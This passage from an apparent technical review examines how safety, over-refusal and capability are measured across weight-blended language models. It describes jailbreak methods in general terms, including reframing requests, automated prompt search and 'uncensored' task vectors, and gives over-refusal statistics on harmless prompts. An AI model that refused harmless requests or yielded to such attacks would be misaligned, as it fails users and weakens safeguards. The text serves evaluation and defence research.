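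In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as harmful only if both the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 labelled it so. They checked this rule against their own labels for 100 responses, 41% of them harmful, and it matched 84. Chance agreement works out at about 53%, so κ = (0.84 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53) = 0.66. κ was 0.78 for the HarmBench classifier alone and 0.42 for Llama Guard 3 alone.

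Requiring two judges to agree made the labels worse than using the better judge alone. The rule removes false alarms, but it also discards harmful answers that only one judge caught. The difference between 0.66 and 0.78 is roughly five labels in 100, so it is weak evidence. The choice between the two judges matters more, since Llama Guard 3 alone gave attack success rates 10 to 40 points higher than the joint rule.

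*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a much better result for the same model, Llama Guard 3, with κ = 0.90 on 97 responses. The model's five errors were all safe answers labelled as harmful, and Ma and colleagues also found that it erred in this direction. The difference in κ is less surprising given *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which found that judges checked on one model's answers become less reliable on other models, attacks and kinds of harm.

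This is a problem for a sweep because every λ gives a different model. A judge that is accurate at both endpoints could still be wrong in the middle, and the plotted curve would then partly reflect changes in the judge's error rate. Hand-labelling a few dozen answers at several values of λ would help detect this. Comparing two judges' overall rates is a weaker check, since two judges can have the same rate while flagging different answers. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), safety judges agreed only moderately on individual responses.

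### Answers that comply but are useless

Some answers neither refuse a harmful request nor help with it. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and translated the models' answers back into English. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when scored by phrase matching, but in only 2.7% when a language model graded how useful the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 had translated the request instead of answering it.

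The grading instructions came from StrongREJECT, the test that Souly and colleagues designed for this problem. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then grades it from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and again for how convincing it is. With r = 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c for the two grades, the score is

$$\text{score}=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, as does a compliant answer that is completely vague and unconvincing, with grades of 1 and 1. An answer with grades of 4 and 3 scores 0.625, and only a specific, fully convincing answer scores 1. Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers on the same scale from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were each too high by 0.01 on average, while phrase matching was too high by 0.48.

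Blends can produce useless answers without any attack. In Jeong and colleagues' rescaling experiment, a Llama blend whose coefficients summed to 3.5 could no longer do mathematics or write code. Such a model may answer a harmful request with gibberish. Phrase matching would count the gibberish as harmful, and ASR would spike at that coefficient, whereas StrongREJECT would score it 0.

HarmBench counts a request for malicious software as successful if the model clearly tries to write the code, even if the code has errors. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's willingness to do harm from its ability. StrongREJECT instead combines the two, because an attacker needs a model that is both willing and able to help.

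The choice of rule depends on the purpose. Counting attempts makes more sense for learning whether blending restored refusals. To estimate how much help a malicious user would get, the graded score is better, but it can change along the path even when the model's willingness doesn't. It may rise towards the fine-tuned endpoint because the model has become more knowledgeable, or fall because the blend has lost ability, which can be mistaken for improved safety. Reporting the refusal part of the score separately from the two grades would show whether willingness or the quality of the responses had changed.

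A binary rate and a graded one can also contradict each other. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) describes a fine-tuning method meant to preserve refusals and reports both kinds of score for Gemma-2-9B on AdvBench. The ASR was 1.25% and the refusal rate 98.74%, yet 22.64% of answers received the top or nearly the top grade for harm. If all three figures cover the same answers, at least a fifth were counted as both refusals and severely harmful. Some may have opened with a refusal and then complied, or one of the judges may have been badly wrong. In either case, the ASR alone would have made the model look much safer than the graded score did.

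### SkillSafe-Bench: 120 merged models on fixed prompts

SkillSafe-Bench, by Ma and colleagues, is the largest controlled sweep of this kind. They added two task vectors separately to each of three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). One vector came from fine-tuning the model on mathematics, and the other from a publicly available "uncensored" version of the model, altered to stop it refusing. They combined the weights by four methods (task arithmetic, linear averaging, TIES and DARE-TIES) at five values of the coefficient λ, which makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 120 models. For every method, λ = 0 is the original model and larger values add more of the task vector.

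Each model answered the 400 HarmBench text requests, and the two-judge rule labelled the answers. With task arithmetic, the attack success rates were as follows, in percent:

| Base and added skill | λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen, uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama, mathematics | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
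| Llama, uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Mistral, uncensored | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

The merging method had little effect on harmful compliance. At any given coefficient, the four methods' rates were within 3.5 points of one another. Part of that spread is noise. With a single task vector, linear averaging and task arithmetic both reduce to θ0 + λτ and should produce the same model, but their rates differ by up to 2.6 points. The grid therefore compares only three distinct methods, and differences of two or three points between them mean little.

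The effect of the mathematics vector depended on the base model. Mistral, which already answered nearly half of the harmful requests, became less safe with either vector, and by λ = 1 the mathematics vector had reduced its safety as much as the uncensored one. On Qwen and Llama, the uncensored vector raised the ASR as expected, but the mathematics vector seemed to make both models safer at every coefficient.

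Ma and colleagues traced that last result largely to the copyright requests. For these, HarmBench has a special check that compares the answer with the protected text and counts a success only if enough of the wording matches, because a language model has trouble distinguishing an attempt to copy a song from a new song in the same style. Ma and colleagues had instead used their two general judges, which flagged 21% of the original and mathematics-tuned models' answers to copyright requests. HarmBench's own check flagged none of the same answers.

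The apparent gain in safety was thus mostly a change in how often the judges mistakenly found copyright violations. Breaking the ASR down by request type would have revealed this, unlike the overall ASR, and takes no extra model runs.

### The same blends under attack

A fixed list of requests shows how a model treats people who ask plainly and give up after one refusal. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the model by rephrasing a request, disguising its purpose, or using software to search for wording that works on that model. Ma and colleagues note that the safety evidence on merging comes almost entirely from fixed prompts, with *EnchTable* as an exception.

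An automated search was run on 50 randomly chosen HarmBench requests, using a model's internal calculations to find effective changes to each prompt. It was applied to the three original models and 18 of the task-arithmetic blends. Each pair of figures gives the attack success rate on these requests before and after the search, in percent.

| Model | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 → 48 | 20 → 22 | 50 → 50 |
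| Mathematics, λ = 0.2 | 24 → 38 | 8 → 6 | 54 → 58 |
| Mathematics, λ = 0.6 | 10 → 28 | 6 → 12 | 64 → 54 |
| Mathematics, λ = 1.0 | 12 → 36 | 4 → 10 | 58 → 56 |
| Uncensored, λ = 0.2 | 30 → 40 | 24 → 30 | 52 → 66 |
| Uncensored, λ = 0.6 | 52 → 54 | 30 → 34 | 58 → 68 |
| Uncensored, λ = 1.0 | 66 → 58 | 42 → 34 | 68 → 60 |

On the fixed prompts, the Qwen and Llama mathematics blends at λ = 0.6 have similar harmful compliance rates, 10% and 6%. Under attack, the rates rise to 28% and 12%. When Ma and colleagues gave the search five times as many steps, Qwen's rate rose to 40% and Llama's stayed at 12%. The copyright problem doesn't explain the gap either, because excluding the copyright requests raises the average increase for Qwen's mathematics blends from 17 points to 25.

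A simpler attack succeeded more often. It tried each request with several publicly known framings and kept the answer that looked least like a refusal. It succeeded on 66% to 76% of requests with Qwen's mathematics blends and 22% to 24% with Llama's, although it is not strictly adaptive, since it uses the same framings for every model.

Merging did not cause Qwen's weakness. The original Qwen gave way to the same framings 76% of the time, so the blends inherited the problem. Three more bases, each with a mathematics vector at λ = 0.6, show how well a fixed list can hide such a weakness:

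| Base | Fixed prompts | Known framings | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 70% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 60% | 4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 14% | 32% |

Gemma's blend had the lowest fixed-prompt rate in the study but answered 60% of the requests once they were reframed. Phi-4-mini's blend looks robust to the framings but weak against the automated search, and Gemma's shows the opposite pattern. Ma and colleagues think their search, at its short setting, works unevenly across model families, and they rank these three bases by the framings alone. A more cautious reading is that a model's harmful compliance rate is at least as high as the highest rate found by any attack.

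The seven Qwen models rank in almost the same order by ASR on fixed prompts as by ASR under the automated search, and the two orders are nearly as close for Llama. Ma and colleagues conclude that a low ASR on fixed prompts reveals nothing about safety under attack. Their data support this for comparisons between bases, but the claim seems too strong along a single path, at least for the automated search. A developer who used fixed prompts to compare blends of one Qwen model would have ranked them about right, but would have badly underestimated how often the safest-looking ones could be broken.

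The known framings make even that ranking unreliable. At λ = 0.6, Qwen's mathematics blend scores 10.0% on the 400 fixed prompts and its uncensored blend scores 46.0%. With the framings, they score 70% and 72% on the 50 requests. A plot's safety axis would therefore show a large difference between the two models if it used the fixed prompts, but almost none if it used the framed requests.

With only 50 requests, each one accounts for two percentage points, so many of the smaller differences could be sampling error. The automated search covered only one merging method and three of the five coefficients. Before the study, Ma and colleagues planned to report a general gap between fixed and attacked rates as their main result only if it averaged more than 15 points. The gap did not hold across all the bases, so they reported the difference between bases instead and acknowledged that this departed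 from their plan. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion weights.

Coverage is thin mainly because of computing time. The fixed prompts take minutes per model, but the automated search takes about three hours for 50 requests, so running it on all 120 blends would take about 360 hours on one graphics processor. The known framings need no search, so they are quick enough to run at every λ, and in this study they exposed more of Qwen's and Gemma's weakness than the search did.

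## Scoring over-refusal and capability

A blend can lower its attack success rate (ASR) by refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, trained a reasoning model with 7 billion weights in two ways. One used STAR-1, a set of worked examples of safe answers, and the other taught the model to judge whether its own answers were safe. On StrongREJECT's harmful requests, the ASR fell from 50.2% to 2.9% with STAR-1 and to 7.0% with self-judging. ASR alone would favour the STAR-1 model, even though it fully answered only 77.2% of a set of harmless questions, compared with 89.6% for the self-judging model and 90.8% for the original model.

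### XSTest and its three labels

Those harmless questions came from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 safe questions written by hand, 25 of each of ten types. Every question shares a word or topic with dangerous requests. Some ask where to buy a can of coke or how to kill weeds, and others ask about violence in video games, crimes in history or the definition of a drug. A few are contrived, such as why white grapes should not have children. A model that has learned to refuse any request containing the word "kill" will fail many of them.

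A model that answers everything would pass a test made only of safe questions, so the set also contains 200 unsafe counterparts, made by changing as few words as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Mistral's 7B model fully or partly refused only four of the 250 safe questions, but it fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones.

Two people read each response and chose one of three labels. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, however inaccurate. Full refusal includes responses that only suggest doing something else. Partial refusal mixes the two, as in a Llama 2 response that began with an objection to "killing" time at an airport and then listed ways to pass the time there.

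Most studies reduce these labels to one rate, and the result depends on how they do it. Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), fully refused 38.0% of the safe questions and partly refused 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 38.0% if only full refusals count, or 59.6% if partial refusals count too. Phrase matching gave a rate of 48.4%. GPT-4, judging the responses with the same three labels, found 30.4% full and 5.6% partial refusals, so it missed most of the partial refusals.

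A single refusal rate also combines full and partial refusals, which users experience differently. On questions that used figures of speech, Llama 2 fully refused 12% and partly refused 68%, so users usually got an answer after a lecture. On questions set in safe contexts such as video games and sport, it fully refused 96% and partly refused the rest. The combined rates of 80% and 100% make the two results look much more similar than they are.

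Counting every partial refusal as a refusal makes a model look stricter than it is on harmless requests and safer than it is on harmful ones, since a user who receives a warning followed by bomb-making instructions still has the instructions. Reporting full and partial refusals separately at every λ is better, especially if the two endpoints hedge differently.

### OR-Bench

XSTest has become too easy for some models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70B properly answers nearly all of XSTest's safe questions, which leaves little room to distinguish one good blend from another. They used language models to build a larger test. For each of ten categories, such as privacy and violence, a model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful requests. The team removed duplicates and had the same model rewrite each remaining request as five that were meant to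 sound alarming but be safe. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. A rewrite that failed the vote could still enter the set if another model's answer to it was harmless.

OR-Bench contains 80,000 prompts. Its Hard-1K subset has about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. A separate set of about 600 harmful prompts, OR-Bench-Toxic, helps identify models that answer everything.

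Some of the "safe" prompts are probably harmful. In a check against expert labels, the voting models let through 16% of the harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewrites were harmful, which is above their estimate of the true share, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be too. At that rate, the 80,000 prompts would include 1,440 harmful ones, more than the whole of Hard-1K. Hard-1K consists of prompts that models refuse, so mislabelled prompts could be fairly common in it, and a model with good judgement might never reach a 0% refusal rate.

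A Hard-1K rate doesn't predict how often ordinary users will be refused, because the prompts were chosen for having been refused by other models. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of them and Llama-3.1-70B refused 3.0%. Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use.

OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that those which refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. GPT-3.5 Turbo moved along this trade-off between releases. Its refusal rate on the safe prompts in Hard-1K fell from 57.4% in an early release to 12.7% in a later one, but the later release refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. A lower attack success rate (ASR) is therefore weak evidence that a blend distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones better.

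### When the tests disagree

For the first six tokens of an answer, AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) blends the next-token probabilities of a main model with those of a small safety-trained model. The coefficient α is the safety-trained model's share. The main model then writes the rest alone. AlignBeam produces three answers this way, and a judge picks the safest. Although α blends probabilities rather than weights, sweeping it raises the same measurement problems as sweeping λ.

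With the untuned Llama-3.1-8B as the main model, the refusal rates were as follows, in percent:

| Test | Main model alone | α = 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 16.6 | 38.0 | 75.8 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| XSTest | 6.7 | 5.6 | 16.4 | 24.4 | 24.0 |
| OR-Bench Hard-1K | 15.1 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 19.2 |

Raising α from 0.25 to 0.50 increases refusals of harmful prompts by 15 points. Over-refusal rises by only 0.4 points on OR-Bench but by 8 points on XSTest.

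The starting values weaken the claim that over-refusal on OR-Bench stays flat. In the study's main run, the unmixed model refused 11.0% of OR-Bench Hard-1K and 5.6% of XSTest. At α = 0.50, the rates were 22.3% and 40.0%, so the OR-Bench rate roughly doubled. Chawla and colleagues attribute the different starting values to separate sampling. But sampling does not easily explain why the XSTest refusal rate was 24.4% in one run and 40.0% in another at the same α, since two repeats of the main run with new random seeds gave 40.0% and 45.6%.

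Chawla and colleagues list XSTest with 450 prompts, the full set, which includes 200 unsafe ones. If their refusal rate covers all 450, a perfect model would refuse 44.4%, and a rise to 40.0% could be mostly an improvement. They also treat OR-Bench-Toxic as a set of harmless prompts, so they count a rise in refusals from 12.3% to 56.8% as over-refusal. Under Cui's labels, those prompts are toxic and the rise is an improvement.

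Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) provide firmer evidence in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* that over-refusal tests can disagree. They used prompts from Hard-1K and a third test, OKTest, along with 66 safe XSTest questions that Llama-2-7B-Chat was especially inclined to refuse. The figures are percentages of harmless prompts answered.

| Model | OR-Bench Hard-1K | XSTest, hard subset | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|
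| Gemma-7B | 60.9 | 56.1 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3 | 86.4 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3-8B with a safety system prompt | 0.7 | 68.2 | 94.0 |

Gemma refuses less than Llama on OR-Bench and more on the other two tests. Adding the system prompt makes Llama refuse almost every OR-Bench prompt but barely changes its refusals on OKTest. Each test covers a different range of difficulty, so a sweep that uses only one can miss changes outside that range.

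Matching phrases to detect refusals can create further differences. Chawla's list of refusal phrases includes the single words "illegal" and "harmful", so a good answer to "What is armed robbery?" could count as a refusal. Phrase matching can also miss refusals, and this error is larger. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct served as the safety-trained model, phrase matching found refusals in 7.1% of responses to AdvBench, while a judge found 99.6% of the responses harmless. If the models at the two ends of a path decline requests in different words, a phrase-based over-refusal curve will partly reflect the change in wording.

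### Choosing a capability score

| Score | What it detects | Usable range |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with checkable answers (GSM8K for mathematics, MBPP for code) | Loss of a skill, or of the required answer format | From 0 to wherever good models stop improving |
| Broad multiple choice (MMLU) | Loss of general knowledge | 25 to 100, because guessing among four options earns 25 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | Failure to meet checkable demands, such as a word limit | From somewhat above 0, because broken text can meet some demands by accident |
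| Text similarity (ROUGE, BERTScore, chrF) | Departure from a reference answer | Narrow for open questions, wider for translation |
| Win rate (AlpacaEval) | Loss of overall quality, including needless refusals | 0 to 100, with 50 meaning parity with the reference model |

Some sweeps add a score of another kind. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* measures calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

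Multiple-choice benchmarks are convenient but can miss large changes in behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the system prompt that cut the share of OR-Bench prompts Llama-3-8B answered from 27.3% to 0.7% lowered its MMLU score only from 66.9% to 66.7%. MMLU is usually scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, so the model doesn't write a reply and can't refuse. The model's score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, so one broad benchmark isn't a safe substitute for another.

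A benchmark can hide a loss of capability if the model already scores at or below chance. Chawla and colleagues report that AlignBeam lowered a medical model's accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions by only 0.4 points, from 13.1% to 12.7%. Guessing would score 25% with four options or 20% with five, so the model had almost no measured ability to lose. They also ran the capability tests with different settings from the safety tests, using one candidate answer instead of three and a more permissive prompt for the safety-trained model. Because of this difference, even a suitable benchmark would not have shown how much the safer configuration reduced capability.

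Text-similarity scores can be used for medical advice and other open questions with no single right answer, but they don't check whether an answer is correct. Farn and colleagues use one for their medical blends. ROUGE counts shared words, and BERTScore compares words by meaning. Cui and colleagues give a BERTScore of 0.77 for the pair "How to kill mosquitoes" and "How to kill bedbugs", so an answer that names the wrong drug could also score well. Under AlignBeam, the medical model's BERTScore went from 0.759 to 0.755. To interpret a change that small, a tester could shuffle the reference answers among the questions and rescore the same responses to find what an off-topic answer would score.

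Similarity works better for translation, because a sentence has fewer good translations than a medical question has good answers. Jeong and colleagues use chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. In the experiment where mathematics and coding both fell to zero, multiplying the coefficients of a Llama blend by 3.5 reduced chrF from 32.1 to 4.3. IFEval scores fell more slowly. With the coefficients multiplied by 3, the blend had already lost both skills but still followed the instructions in 24.4% of IFEval's prompts.

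Scores on small tests also change in large steps. In Zhang's study, the STAR-1 version of an 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.7% on a 30-problem mathematics competition, down from 83.3%, a difference of two problems.

### One path scored on all three axes

Studies of weight blending rarely report harmful compliance, over-refusal and capability together. Jeong and colleagues reported all three for the final blends in their comparison of search methods, but not for every coefficient they tried. They measured refusals on 749 harmful and 940 harmless prompts from the WildGuardTest set.

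Three of their Llama blends happen to lie on one path. It runs from Meta's instruction-tuned model (λ = 0) to a safety-tuned model with the same base (λ = 1).

| Score | λ = 0.30 | λ = 0.32 | λ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 75.6 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 16.3 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.6 | 74.3 | 69.3 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 57.2 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
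| Instruction following (IFEval) | 37.9 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Win rate (AlpacaEval) | 34.8 | 32.9 | 10.0 |
| Translation (chrF) | 31.8 | 35.5 | 49.7 |

Oddly, the blend with the largest share of the safety-tuned model refuses the fewest harmful prompts. Meta's model also had safety training, so both ends of this path are safety-trained models.

Which blend looks better depends on the capability score. λ = 0.30 leads λ = 0.50 by 25 points on AlpacaEval win rate but trails it by 18 on translation. On IFEval, the difference is within sampling error, even though Jeong and colleagues use IFEval and AlpacaEval as two measures of the same skill. Some of this disagreement may come from formatting, because the AlpacaEval prompts used the chat format intended for Meta's model and the translation prompts did not.

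### Lost ability that passes for safety

A response must be coherent for a judge to rate it harmful. On HarmBench and AdvBench requests, Chawla's untuned Llama-3.1-8B used a refusal phrase in 16.9% of its responses, but the judge rated 51.7% of them harmless. The researchers attribute most of the 35-point gap to incoherent or repetitive text. A blend damaged by merging could appear safer for the same reason.

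An over-refusal test can miss a loss of capability, because gibberish contains no refusal. XSTest's labels, even when applied carefully, miss milder losses because they count a direct but wrong answer as full compliance.

Suppose three blends all have an ASR of 5%. Blend A refuses selectively, B refuses broadly and C is mostly incoherent. These invented scores, in percent, show how they might differ:

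| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful requests refused | 93 | 94 | 20 |
| Harmful requests with neither a refusal nor a harmful answer | 2 | 1 | 75 |
| Harmless requests refused, fully or partly | 8 | 60 | 5 |
| MMLU | 66 | 66 | 31 |
| GSM8K | 74 | 73 | 2 |

Over-refusal scores distinguish B from the other blends. Capability scores distinguish C but barely separate A from B, so omitting either axis would leave one bad blend undetected.

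Combining the scores can bring the problem back. Jeong and colleagues use a balanced safety score,

$$S_{\text{bal}}=\frac{R_h+(100-R_b)}{2}$$

where R_h is the percentage of harmful prompts refused and R_b the percentage of harmless ones refused. Refusing everything earns 50, as does refusing nothing. On Gemma, the search method whose blends refused the most harmful prompts, 66.6% on average, also refused 19.3% of the harmless ones, and tied for the lowest balanced score of eleven methods.

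In the invented example, A scores 92.5, B scores 67 and C, the incoherent blend, scores 57.5. If a researcher makes the seemingly harmless change of replacing R_h with 100 minus the ASR, the scores become 93.5, 67.5 and 95, which puts C first.

The simplest protection is to run the harmful, harmless and capability prompts on every blend with identical settings. Jeong and colleagues did not run harmless prompts on their rescaled Llama blends, so the high refusal rates of the broken ones are hard to interpret. Those blends may have kept refusing after losing their other abilities, or the classifier may have misclassified broken text as refusal. Harmless prompts would have shown whether the blends refused those too.

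Safety comparisons are also more informative between blends of similar ability. A developer could set a limit in advance, such as a loss of no more than two points on each capability test, and compare safety only among blends that stay within it. The limit needs to be wider than the measurement noise. Jeong and colleagues caution against reading much into differences of about one point between nearby models.

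Testers can check for incoherent output directly by tracking the share of harmful requests that get neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. WildGuard already labels both refusal and harmfulness, so this takes no extra runs. If the share rises at some λ, it is worth reading a sample of those responses, because some may be polite refusals that the classifier missed and others may be coherent answers to a different question.

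## What published sweeps found

Most published sweeps find a blend that regains much of the lost safety and keeps most of the added skill. In some sweeps, harmful compliance changes steadily with λ, while in others it stays flat and then jumps.

### An aligned model and its fine-tuned descendant

In a sweep released in December 2024, Farn and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on four tasks: reasoning, medical assistance, code generation and tool use. They averaged three LoRA training runs for each of the twelve combinations. They blended each fine-tuned model (λ = 1) with the aligned original (λ = 0). For comparison, they trained models with weight decay and dropout, two standard regularization methods that need no extra data.

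Medical assistance on Llama gave the most striking result. The last two columns are attack success rates (ASR) in percent.

| Model | Task score (BERTScore) | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned original | 0.524 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.571 | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned with weight decay | 0.574 | 23.3 | 32.2 |
| Fine-tuned with dropout | 0.574 | 22.3 | 31.4 |
| Linear blend | 0.574 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
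| DARE blend | 0.576 | 5.6 | 23.4 |
| SLERP blend | 0.579 | 5.8 | 24.3 |

Fine-tuning raised the HEx-PHI rate by 37.6 points, and the linear blend removed 34.8 of them with no loss of task score.

BERTScore is weak evidence of medical skill, though. The original Llama, with no medical fine-tuning, already scores 0.524. Fine-tuning adds only 0.047, and the six versions with medical training score within 0.008 of one another. A blend could have lost some medical knowledge without its BERTScore reflecting the loss.

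The difference in merging method probably doesn't explain the gap between the linear and SLERP blends. At the same λ, SLERP and linear averaging produce almost identical models when the weights are this close, and the merging software that Farn and colleagues used falls back on linear averaging for nearly parallel weights. The blends may instead differ in λ, which Farn and colleagues chose separately for each method by the task score on validation data, without considering safety. If this selection gave SLERP and DARE a larger λ, all three blends are points on roughly the same curve. In that case, the HEx-PHI rate rises by 20 points over a part of the curve where the task score changes by 0.005.

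The first version of the paper reported a best λ of about 0.5 to 0.6, although its grid listed only 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The grid in the later version runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

Linear blending had smaller effects in the other eleven combinations. It lowered the HEx-PHI rate in ten of the twelve, but the second-largest drop was 7.4 points, for code generation on Llama. Fine-tuning had often done little damage to repair. Qwen gave harmful answers to 9.1% of the requests before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning it on code lowered the rate to 8.0%. For tool use on Qwen, blending raised the rate from 8.1% to 9.4%.

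The Llama reasoning result is better evidence than the medical result because the task has checkable answers. Accuracy was 61.3% for the original model, 67.8% for the fine-tuned model and 69.2% for the linear blend. The blend's HEx-PHI rate was 6.4%, about half the fine-tuned model's 12.4%. The linear blend beat the fine-tuned model on the task and on both safety tests in eight of the twelve combinations. So blending with the original often causes no loss that these tests can detect, at least when the fine-tuning data is harmless and the models have nine billion weights or fewer.

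Results differed between kinds of harm, which the overall rate does not show. The original Llama's harmful answers on HEx-PHI all concerned malware, political campaigning or privacy violations. After fine-tuning on reasoning or medicine, it gave harmful answers in all eleven categories. Blending reduced harmful answers in most categories, but some did not improve.

The version that Farn and colleagues published in November 2025 tests instruction following, which fine-tuning had damaged and blending largely restored. It doesn't test over-refusal. This omission is less serious than on some other paths, because these blends move back towards a released model whose behaviour with harmless requests developers can test separately. But the published scores don't show whether a blend refuses more than either endpoint.

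### Blending only some of the layers

Farn's blends apply one λ to the whole model. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues blend only the layers that seem to have lost safety. They also replace the original model at the safe end of the path with a copy given extra safety training on 100 to 2,500 examples.

To pick the layers, they subtract the pre-trained model's weights from the aligned model's. The result for each layer, V, shows how alignment changed that layer. They then take the layer's fine-tuning update, U_task, and the part of it that follows the directions in V, and compute ρ, the cosine of the angle between the two:

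$$\rho=\frac{\langle U_{\text{task}},\,C\,U_{\text{task}}\rangle}{\lVert U_{\text{task}}\rVert\,\lVert C\,U_{\text{task}}\rVert},\qquad C=\frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

A low ρ means that fine-tuning pushed the layer mostly in directions alignment had not used. If ρ is below a threshold τ, the layer gets a blend of the fine-tuned update and the safe model's update, U_safe:

$$U=\alpha\,U_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)\,U_{\text{safe}}$$

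Here α = 1 is the fine-tuned model and α = 0 is the safe one. The other layers keep their fine-tuned updates in full. Raising τ brings more layers into the blend, and at τ = 1 the method is ordinary blending of the whole model.

Djuhera and colleagues tested four models. After fine-tuning on GSM8K's mathematics problems, the models gave these percentages of harmful answers on a test called DirectHarm, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge:

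| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Safest safety-trained copy | SafeMERGE blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0 | 27.8 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3 | 28.3 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 25.3 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2 | 22.1 | 5.8 | 10.1 |

The blends close 74% to 92% of the safety gap between the fine-tuned model and the safest copy. Llama-2's mathematics score falls from 27.4% to 27.0%, and the other three models' scores rise slightly. Three of the blends are safer than the original models. Blending with the original would be unlikely to achieve this, so some of the gain probably comes from the extra safety training.

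The best results came when the safe model supplied only 10% to 40% of the weight in the blended layers. For Llama-3.1, a good setting was a 20% share in 29 of the 64 LoRA updates, or about 9% averaged across all 64. For Qwen-2, it was 30% in 34 of 56, or about 18% on average. Blending as few as eight updates reduced harmful answers substantially.

The choice of layers also mattered. When the researchers picked layers by how far fine-tuning had moved them, rather than by direction as in the standard method, Llama-3.1's mathematics score fell from 78.5% to 42.1% and its rate of harmful answers rose from 8.8% to 17.4%.

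Djuhera and colleagues varied τ with α fixed, then α with τ fixed, but did not publish a grid of both. They note that the best value of one depends on the other, so an untested pair may work better. The plots that guided their choice of settings used DirectHarm, as does the table, so the table's scores may be somewhat too favorable. HEx-PHI is a partial check, and the Llama-3.1 blend also improved on it, from 14.7% to 6.3%.

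The SafeMERGE paper's comparison with whole-model blending is harder to accept. On Qwen-2.5, its version of Farn and colleagues' method scored only 65.7% on mathematics, compared with 78.4% for SafeMERGE. But its formula for that method adds half of the aligned model's weights to all of the fine-tuned model's, so the proportions add up to 1.5 instead of 1, as they do in Farn and colleagues' work. Farn and colleagues' own Qwen blends lost almost no task performance.

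Llama-2 scored 23.6% on MMLU before any fine-tuning, which is below chance, so an unchanged score is no evidence that blending preserved knowledge. The main results also omit the over-refusal rate, which matters here because training a model to respond safely to harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones.

### From the pre-trained model to the instruction-tuned one

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (October 2025), Hu, Minixhofer and Collier studied a much longer path, blending pre-trained Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models (λ = 0) with their developers' instruction-tuned versions (λ = 1).

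Their main interest was calibration, which instruction tuning damages badly. They measured it by expected calibration error (ECE). The test sorts a model's answers into groups B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where n is the number of answers. A model that is 93% confident on average and right 40% of the time has an ECE of at least 0.53. That is about where the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B ended up on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

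The table follows Gemma-3-12B along the path. Higher is better for every column except ECE and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

| λ | MMLU-Pro | ECE on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH (hardest level) | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
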